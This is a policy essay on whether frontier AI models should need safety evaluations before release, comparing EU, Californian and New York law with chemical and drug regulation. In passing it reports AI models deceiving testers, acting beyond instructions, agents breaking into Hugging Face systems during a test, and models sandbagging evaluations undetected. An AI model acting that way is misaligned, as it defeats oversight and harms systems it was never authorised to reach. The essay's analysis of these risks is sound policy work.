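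An analysis of the April 2026 update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its new early-warning levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. The same is true of all three companies, each of which has to supply the evidence and also decides whether it is enough.

### Hazards without a threshold

A threshold can trigger safeguards only for a hazard that a company has chosen to include. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five criteria OpenAI introduced in 2025 for deciding which capabilities get thresholds. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five. OpenAI put others, such as self-replication and deliberate underperformance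 in tests, in a research category without thresholds.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only things that someone has named and can measure. The "measurable" criterion is the most troubling one for unassessed hazards, because a capability that nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold. The capabilities with the least evidence therefore face the weakest rules. Similarly, the EPA sets no reference dose for a chemical when the data are too poor.

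OpenAI has a practical reason for the criterion, since a threshold that nobody can measure would either never apply or apply to every model. But the company could set a different default for hazards that nobody can measure yet, such as limiting how many people can use the model until someone develops a test.

Whether large-scale manipulation has a risk threshold depends on which company made the model. OpenAI's first framework included manipulation among its risks, but Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the company no longer treats it as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its terms of use and other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, and the EU's code lists it too.

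Other hazards aren't on any company's list of thresholds. The effects on a child of using a chatbot companion for ten years may be neither immediate nor irreversible, so they would probably not meet OpenAI's criteria. Companies test for some of these harms under other policies, and OpenAI, for example, reports tests of how its models treat users under 18. But a poor or missing result in those tests doesn't activate the framework's safeguards.

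### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table with a general duty to test frontier models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on the computing power used in training. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and must assess and reduce the systemic risks.

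The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signatories must assess every covered model for the code's four main risks and look for other systemic risks that the model might pose. They must decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and hold the model back or take other measures if a risk exceeds that level.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

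The code includes an equivalent of read-across. A company can do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must have a similar design and score no higher than the old one on quick tests of relevant capabilities. That seems sensible for a smaller version of a well-studied model, but it depends on the quick tests covering the right capabilities. A small change in training could also matter as much as the small difference between hexane and heptane. Quick capability tests would probably have missed the hostile answers that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in GPT-4o.

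If a company hasn't done an evaluation, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself, or require the company to take measures. It can also restrict the model or order the company to withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, so there is little record of how the Commission uses them.

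The company doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model. A signatory normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. A model with no evaluation can therefore be on sale illegally. REACH is stricter, since ECHA withholds a registration number if the dossier is incomplete.

### State laws that enforce companies' promises

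GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for the EU's Act and for the laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows those frameworks most closely. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they use the results when deciding whether to release it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

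Suppose a company's framework promises a hacking test for every model but, for self-replication, describes only a discussion among experts. The company would break the law if it released a model without the hacking test, but it wouldn't have to run any experiments on self-replication. The company can choose how to assess self-replication, though a framework that ignored the subject entirely would probably be unlawful, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control.

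A company can also weaken its framework without the state's approval, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation but cannot use the law to keep an untested model off the market.

OpenAI now addresses these legal requirements in California and the EU in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026. The Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach and may go further than the law. This split could limit what California can enforce, because it may be unclear whether breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework violates SB 53.

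The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

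Even the original ban would not have fully solved the problem of missing evaluations. The state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, much as the EPA had to under the old US chemical law, and that is hard when nobody has tested the model.

### Federal measures in 2026

No general US law requires tests of frontier models, but in June 2026 the government twice influenced which ones people could use. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions...* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company that declines to give the government access can still release its model.

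On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. Later in June, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI initially limited the release. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

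The government therefore has a strong power to stop a model but has not matched it with a duty to test. Export controls were designed to keep technology from foreign buyers, and the government can use them whether or not an evaluation exists. A company could lose access to the market even after running excellent tests, or face no government action after running none.

A default works better if people know what evidence would change it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the voluntary framework. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of a model's hacking ability could help attackers, but the government could describe the kind of evidence it wants without publishing the results. Until it does, developers can't easily tell which tests would satisfy it, and the public can't tell whether a delay reflects a real hazard.

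### GPT-6.1 Astra and models released without a report

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on September 28. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that tests had found what the company viewed as high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

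In this case the evaluations existed and gave bad results, so the decision shows what a company will do with evidence of a hazard but is much weaker evidence of what it will do when evaluations are missing. Deception isn't one of the three tracked areas in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI seems to have applied alignment standards it had tightened over the summer, so a hazard without a published threshold can still stop a release if the company wants it to. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

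Companies have also released models with no published evaluation, for several different reasons:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first report on its safety tests about three weeks later. It had described the initial release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
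- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later.

For several weeks, people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 but couldn't see which hazards the developers had looked for, though the developers may have run tests without reporting them. A developer that released a covered model without a report today would violate SB 53. It is less clear whether the law would require a report for GPT-4.1, because models outside the legal definition of a frontier model don't need one.

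A company that tests and discloses can easily look worse than one that doesn't. OpenAI's decision produced headlines about a deceptive model, while the missing reports attracted criticism mainly from people who follow AI safety. Testing could also get companies into trouble under the old US chemical law. Praise for disclosure could partly offset this disadvantage. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard, but they don't know exactly what that standard was.

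### Models used inside companies

Companies use their models for coding and research before releasing them, so an evaluation at release can come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company. Testing before release would not catch a model that misbehaved during training.

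In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. A rule that every model needs an evaluation before use could not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during the evaluation. Testers therefore need a default for models they have not yet tested, and the safest one is to contain the model as if it had the ability they are testing for.

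After the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered all internal runs in which models used tools. OpenAI had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test environments better and extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

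The new system defaults to caution for its most serious alerts. If staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the model's activity. This is practical because a pause of a few hours causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, unlike withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

By September, OpenAI had added an alignment evaluation that a model like GPT-6.1 Astra must pass before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved Astra, argues that companies should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

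The laws only partly cover this stage. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments, by default every three months, which the public doesn't see. In the EU, the Act's main duties apply to models that companies put on the market, and its recitals exclude some purely internal uses. Signatories to the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the AI Office would struggle to notice a missing evaluation if it didn't know the model existed.

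### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check what a company looked for and sometimes find what it missed. OpenAI's tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra included tasks based on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned job. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

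Later that month, UK AISI published its simulations, in which Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the tests covered different situations, but the risk would have looked lower to anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

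Few rules guarantee access for outside evaluators. The EU's code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searched early enough and found no one qualified. SB 53 requires a company to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

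Evaluators need time as well as access. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate new models, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. In a few days, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little chance to develop new ones, so short access mainly reduces the chance of finding hazards the company hasn't already listed.

### Do transparency rules change the default?

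Supporters of transparency laws can argue that regulators don't yet know which tests to require. A fixed list of tests written in early 2025 would not have covered an incident like the Hugging Face one. Under a law like SB 53, companies can improve their tests every few months, and the state can punish them for breaking their promises. Such a law mostly spares smaller developers the cost, and people get useful models without waiting for an agency to clear a backlog like the EPA's.

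Disclosure can also help readers recognise a weak result. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that, when researchers told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Readers can therefore give less weight to results that show no dangerous capabilities in the model.

The argument against relying on transparency is that companies can still, by default, release models when safety evidence is missing. In California, a company may release a model without testing for a particular hazard if it never promised to test for it, and the state can't stop the release even if the company did promise. The fine for breaking that promise may be too small to deter the company. If an evaluation would delay a model by two weeks, and the company would lose $10 million in sales each week, skipping the evaluation would save $20 million, while the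 fine for a single violation is at most $1 million. In the EU, a company with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for the same omission.

Critics also worry that companies will promise less if the state can enforce what they promise. Anthropic's change in 2026 isn't clear evidence of this, since the company gave other reasons and still publishes detailed reports. But companies do have this incentive, and SB 53 sets few minimum requirements to counter it.

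The critics are right on the narrow question of what happens when no evaluation exists. Transparency laws do give outsiders more information, which matters because people often read a missing result as a good one. The laws would do this better if they required a company to list the hazards it had *not* tested for and explain each gap, as EU law already does for some chemicals. Such a list would take very little work, and it would let a hospital choosing between two models see that one developer had tested for a hazard and the other hadn't, though it would still be up to the hospital to refuse the untested model.

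## Can "no data, no market" be applied to AI?

Taken literally, "no data, no market" is a fairly modest rule. REACH requires a company to file test results before it sells a substance, but nobody has to agree that the substance is safe. An AI version would require developers to run certain evaluations and file the results before releasing a model. Most proposals for AI go further.

Suppose a developer's tests can't rule out that its model could help criminals break into hospital networks. Under a data rule, the developer reports this and can then release the model. Under an approval rule, a regulator reads the results first and may refuse to allow the release. Under a licensing rule, the developer needs permission to develop or release such models at all, and the regulator can take that permission away.

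### Proposals to make release depend on evidence

In 2023, outside evaluators were starting to test frontier models, and some people thought a company should be free to release a model if the evaluators found nothing wrong. Others in AI safety objected that this put the burden of proof on a few testers. They wanted developers to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that their models were safe, and a government body to review the evidence. Critics replied that nobody knew what such a proof would look like, so the rule would in effect ban AI development.

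Licensing had support from inside the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license work on the most capable models. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. They pointed out that air travel, power generation and banking already have similar rules.

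*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval process, based mostly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the experiments showed that it met every requirement.

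In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objected that OpenAI's proposal gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require large developers to test for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research, and to hire an independent evaluator. One of its enforcement options comes close to "no data, no market". If a developer failed to publish a required evaluation, an agency could stop it from deploying further models until it did. But the model without the evaluation could already be on sale, so the ban would apply to later models.

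None of this is law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* describes a draft bill from two members of Congress that would require outside audits of frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

### How US drug approval works

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling, much as chemical companies later could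 under the 1976 Act.

Congress reversed this default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then a company has needed the FDA's approval and has had to show that its drug works as well as that it is safe. The process has four main steps:

1. The company tests the drug on cells and animals, then tells the FDA how it plans to test it on people. It can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
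2. It gives the drug to a few dozen people, then to as many as several hundred, and then usually to hundreds or thousands more, whom it compares with patients on a placebo or another treatment.
3. It submits all the results. FDA staff have 6 to 10 months to review them, and can inspect the company's records and factories.
4. After approval, the company has to keep reporting side effects. The FDA can demand further studies or withdraw the drug.

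The 1962 law also covered drugs that companies had introduced since 1938. By 1984, a review of about 3,400 of these products had found roughly 1,050 ineffective.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes from this history that requiring approval can produce the evidence that approval depends on. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The 1984 figures support this. But medical researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, so the 1962 law made companies use a method that already existed. AI developers have no equally trusted method for assessing the risk of loss of control, and it is uncertain whether a legal requirement would produce one.

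### Carpenter and Ezell on an "FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell analysed in 2024 whether this system would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly in four respects:

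- The product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed formula, but "the model" could mean the weights alone, the weights with safety filters, or an agent that can read a company's email.
- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for many of the harms, or even list them all.
- The harm can spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, while malicious code from an AI model can hurt people who have never used one. A trial with volunteers would not measure that.
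- Several parties share the work. One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may connect it to other software, whereas the FDA usually deals with one manufacturer.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval in the future. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests, which could remove some of these obstacles. US drug law developed in a similar way, starting in 1906 with a law against mislabelled and contaminated medicines. That is a reason for patience, though the 1962 law came only after another 56 years and two disasters.

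### What the rule needs in order to work

A rule that makes sales depend on safety data works best under six conditions. Chemicals meet most of them reasonably well, but frontier AI meets few.

| Condition | Industrial chemicals in the EU | Medicines in the US | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed list of tests | Yes | Mostly | For a few hazards |
| Tests that predict harm | Fairly well | Well for common side effects | Mostly unknown |
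| A product that stays the same | Yes | Yes | Only the weights |
| Similar, well-studied cases | Thousands | Many | Few, and soon out of date |
| A simple trigger | Tonnes per year | Any new drug | Training compute, with growing problems |
| An authority that can refuse | For incomplete files | Yes | Mostly after release |

A Belgian company that makes 100 tonnes of a solvent can look up which studies it must submit, and the OECD publishes standard methods for most of them. AI developers have no such list, although the EU's code and Anthropic's proposal name many of the same hazards. A regulator could probably write a usable list of tests of hacking ability today, but would have to keep changing the test tasks because developers could train their models on published ones.

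Chemical tests are imperfect too. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs that had turned out to be toxic to people and found that animal tests had predicted 71% of the toxic effects. This is a rough measure of the tests' power, and possibly too low, because the sample excluded drugs that looked so dangerous in animals that they were never given to people. Nobody can calculate such a figure for AI because there are too few well-documented cases of serious harm. AI testers have the big advantage that they can run thousands of trials on the product itself instead of on rats. However, an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which rats in a cancer test don't do.

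Benzene is the same substance today as when toxicologists first tested it. A saved copy of a model's weights doesn't change either, but developers keep retraining models, and users connect them to new tools. Using a solvent in a new way can change its risk but not its hazards, whereas giving an AI model access to a computer terminal may create a new hazard.

The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. A company can describe in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA agrees, the company doesn't need a new approval for those changes. This would suit routine updates to a frontier model, but not a large jump in ability.

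Assessors can often judge an untested chemical by test results from similar chemicals, a method called read-across. A new frontier model can also be compared with earlier models, but its developer usually built it to do things they can't, so the comparison doesn't cover the abilities most likely to be dangerous. Read-across is much more convincing for a model that is weaker than ones already in wide use, so a regulator could concentrate on the few that are more capable.

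### Tonnes and training compute

REACH applies from one tonne a year, which a company can check in its own sales records. The usual trigger for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

| Rule | Training compute | What counts | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | All training, including fine-tuning and the generation of training data | Companies can contest the classification, and the Commission can add smaller models |
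| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes | The main duties apply to developers with revenue over $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California |
| President Biden's 2023 order (revoked in 2025) | Over 10²⁶ | Operations used in training | A duty to report, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
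| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Operations used in training | AI revenue over $500 million or research spending over $1 billion a year |

When the White House chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no existing model had reached it. Three years later, some frontier models are still below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less training compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that Kaplan's comparison includes the later stages of training, which California also counts.

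Most of those models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic must still have a safety framework if it has trained even one model that meets the definition, but the law wouldn't require it to publish a report for each model that doesn't. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, though another company might not.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the same conclusion about the law. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He defended Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, although he expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

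Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people will encounter a substance, while compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. A tonne of benzene will be as toxic in 2030 as it is now, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount they need fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then cover more and more small developers.

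Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model, so a model with hundreds of millions of users may fall just under the threshold while one with twenty users falls just over it. The EU partly allows for this by letting the Commission use other criteria to classify a model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) lists these criteria, which include the model's benchmark results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

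Compute would probably work better as only one of several triggers. A law could also cover any model that does as well as an already covered model on a few quick tests of hacking and biology, whatever its training compute. Quick tests can miss things, but a developer can't avoid this trigger by training more efficiently.

### Who could refuse

ECHA can refuse to register a substance if its dossier is incomplete. An AI regulator could do the same without much expertise, since it would only have to check that the developer had submitted each required evaluation. Judging from the results whether a model is safe takes much more skill, and Anthropic's framework acknowledges that there is no mature group of independent evaluators yet.

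The EU's AI Office can restrict a model, but a company doesn't need its permission to release one. In the United States, the online law journal Just Security explains that the president's June 2026 order could not have created compulsory licensing without an existing law or a new one from Congress to support it. The government instead used export controls against Anthropic, which LawAI, a legal research group, sees as a sign that federal legislation is urgent.

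Some opponents of approval are also dissatisfied with the present arrangement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an "FDA for AI" to become politicised and to serve the companies it regulates. But it considers the current informal American system worse in some ways, because a formal agency would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals.

### Objections and replies

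The critics in 2023 were partly right that a rule requiring proof of safety would be a ban. Whether it would be depends on how sure the regulator wants to be and how good the tests are. With the prior and false-positive rate from the earlier examples, limiting the probability of a dangerous ability to 1% would require a test with more than 91% power. If the test had only 30% power, even a harmless model that passed it could not meet a 5% limit, so the rule would amount to a ban. A data rule would not, because the developer would only have to run the test and report the result and the test's power.

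Delay is a related complaint. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding up a frontier model could do more harm than holding up a medical treatment, since it could slow progress across the whole economy. A review as long as the FDA's would be a serious problem for products that developers replace within months, but filing the results of existing tests should take much less time.

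The same essay argues that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. AEI, a conservative think tank, warns that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors. This happens to some extent under REACH, where the data cost more per kilogram for small producers. With AI, a $2 million evaluation would add 2% to the cost of a model that cost $100 million to train, but it would double the cost of a $2 million model. A high threshold can spare most small developers this expense.

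That reply gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Under Anthropic's proposal, a startup with little revenue and a modest research budget would have no duties even if its model were as dangerous as any on the market. Legislators can't fully protect small developers and also cover every dangerous model, so they will have to choose which matters more.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to deal with. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. This makes evidence before release more valuable, but the US government may struggle to require it. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

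A market rule can cover foreign models only where they reach the market. It can stop a hospital from buying an unevaluated foreign model, or a cloud company from hosting it, but it can't stop a criminal from downloading the weights. The rule would therefore do more to reduce hazards from ordinary commercial use, such as bad medical advice, than to prevent deliberate attacks.

The last objection is that companies would produce paperwork instead of safety. REACH gives this some support, since many dossiers turned out to be poor. Kierans and colleagues also cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima accident, companies and regulators in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts about safety. An agency could reduce the problem by checking the content of a random sample of reports and suspending sales if a developer missed a deadline for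 correcting one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies can't pick the most lenient. These measures wouldn't stop a developer from doing weak tests on hazards the agency doesn't understand.

### Intermediate designs

Staged release gives a regulator an option between full release and none. A developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then expands access. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions of the model over nine months.

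The rule of three shows why releasing a model in stages helps. Suppose 1,000 people use a model and none is harmed. The risk could still be as high as 0.3% per user, so going straight to 100 million users might harm 300,000 people. Going to 10,000 users first would harm about 30 at most. If no one is harmed at that stage either, the upper bound falls to 0.03%, and the next tenfold expansion would again harm about 30 at most. The calculation assumes that early users resemble later ones and that someone would notice the harm. Neither assumption is likely to hold for terrorism, since a developer's first thousand customers are unlikely to include terrorists.

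Provisional permission is another option. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, provided the company does further trials. But a provisional product can be hard to remove. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on this basis. A follow-up trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug's makers could keep selling it until 2023 while they argued with the FDA. For AI, it would be safer if permission ended automatically after, say, six months unless the developer had supplied the promised evidence, so that the developer would lose by delaying.

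Finally, the list of tests can grow. When an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries emitted smoke on two aircraft within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the American 787s until Boeing had changed the design. The FAA had identified the hazard, but the tests had been too weak, and the agency still needed the power to act after approval.

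An AI regulator could add a test whenever an incident or an outside evaluator revealed a new hazard, and give developers a few months to run it on models already in use. That deadline seems feasible, since UK AISI's new test after the July 2026 incident took about two months. The regulator would also have to drop tests that were no longer informative. Otherwise, false alarms would accumulate until hardly any model could pass every test.

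### The dispute over evidence

How strict the rule should be depends partly on how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI, which is disputed. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and other AI researchers called for policy based on scientific understanding instead of hype. They thought this understanding was still limited, and wanted more research into AI's risks, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm after release. They also wanted governments to work out in advance which findings would justify which responses. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues added that policy should itself help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging evaluations before release and protecting independent researchers who test models.

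Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such calls in 2025. They consider evidence irreplaceable, but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to study familiar, measurable harms than new or diffuse ones, and companies decide which of their findings to publish. Casper and his co-authors also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They propose that governments start with 15 regulatory goals that would help people identify and study AI's risks.

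The history of chemical regulation supports Casper and his co-authors' argument about delay, since thousands of chemicals stayed untested for decades under the 1976 Act. But the 10²⁶ compute threshold supports Bommasani's group. Governments adopted it when they knew little about how compute relates to danger, and three years later it already failed to cover important models.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want developers to disclose more, outsiders to have better access, and governments to help produce evidence instead of waiting for it. Neither thinks a lack of evidence shows that a model is safe. A law requiring developers to run and publish evaluations would give both sides much of what they ask for, but they would still have to settle whether a developer could sell a model before the results were in.
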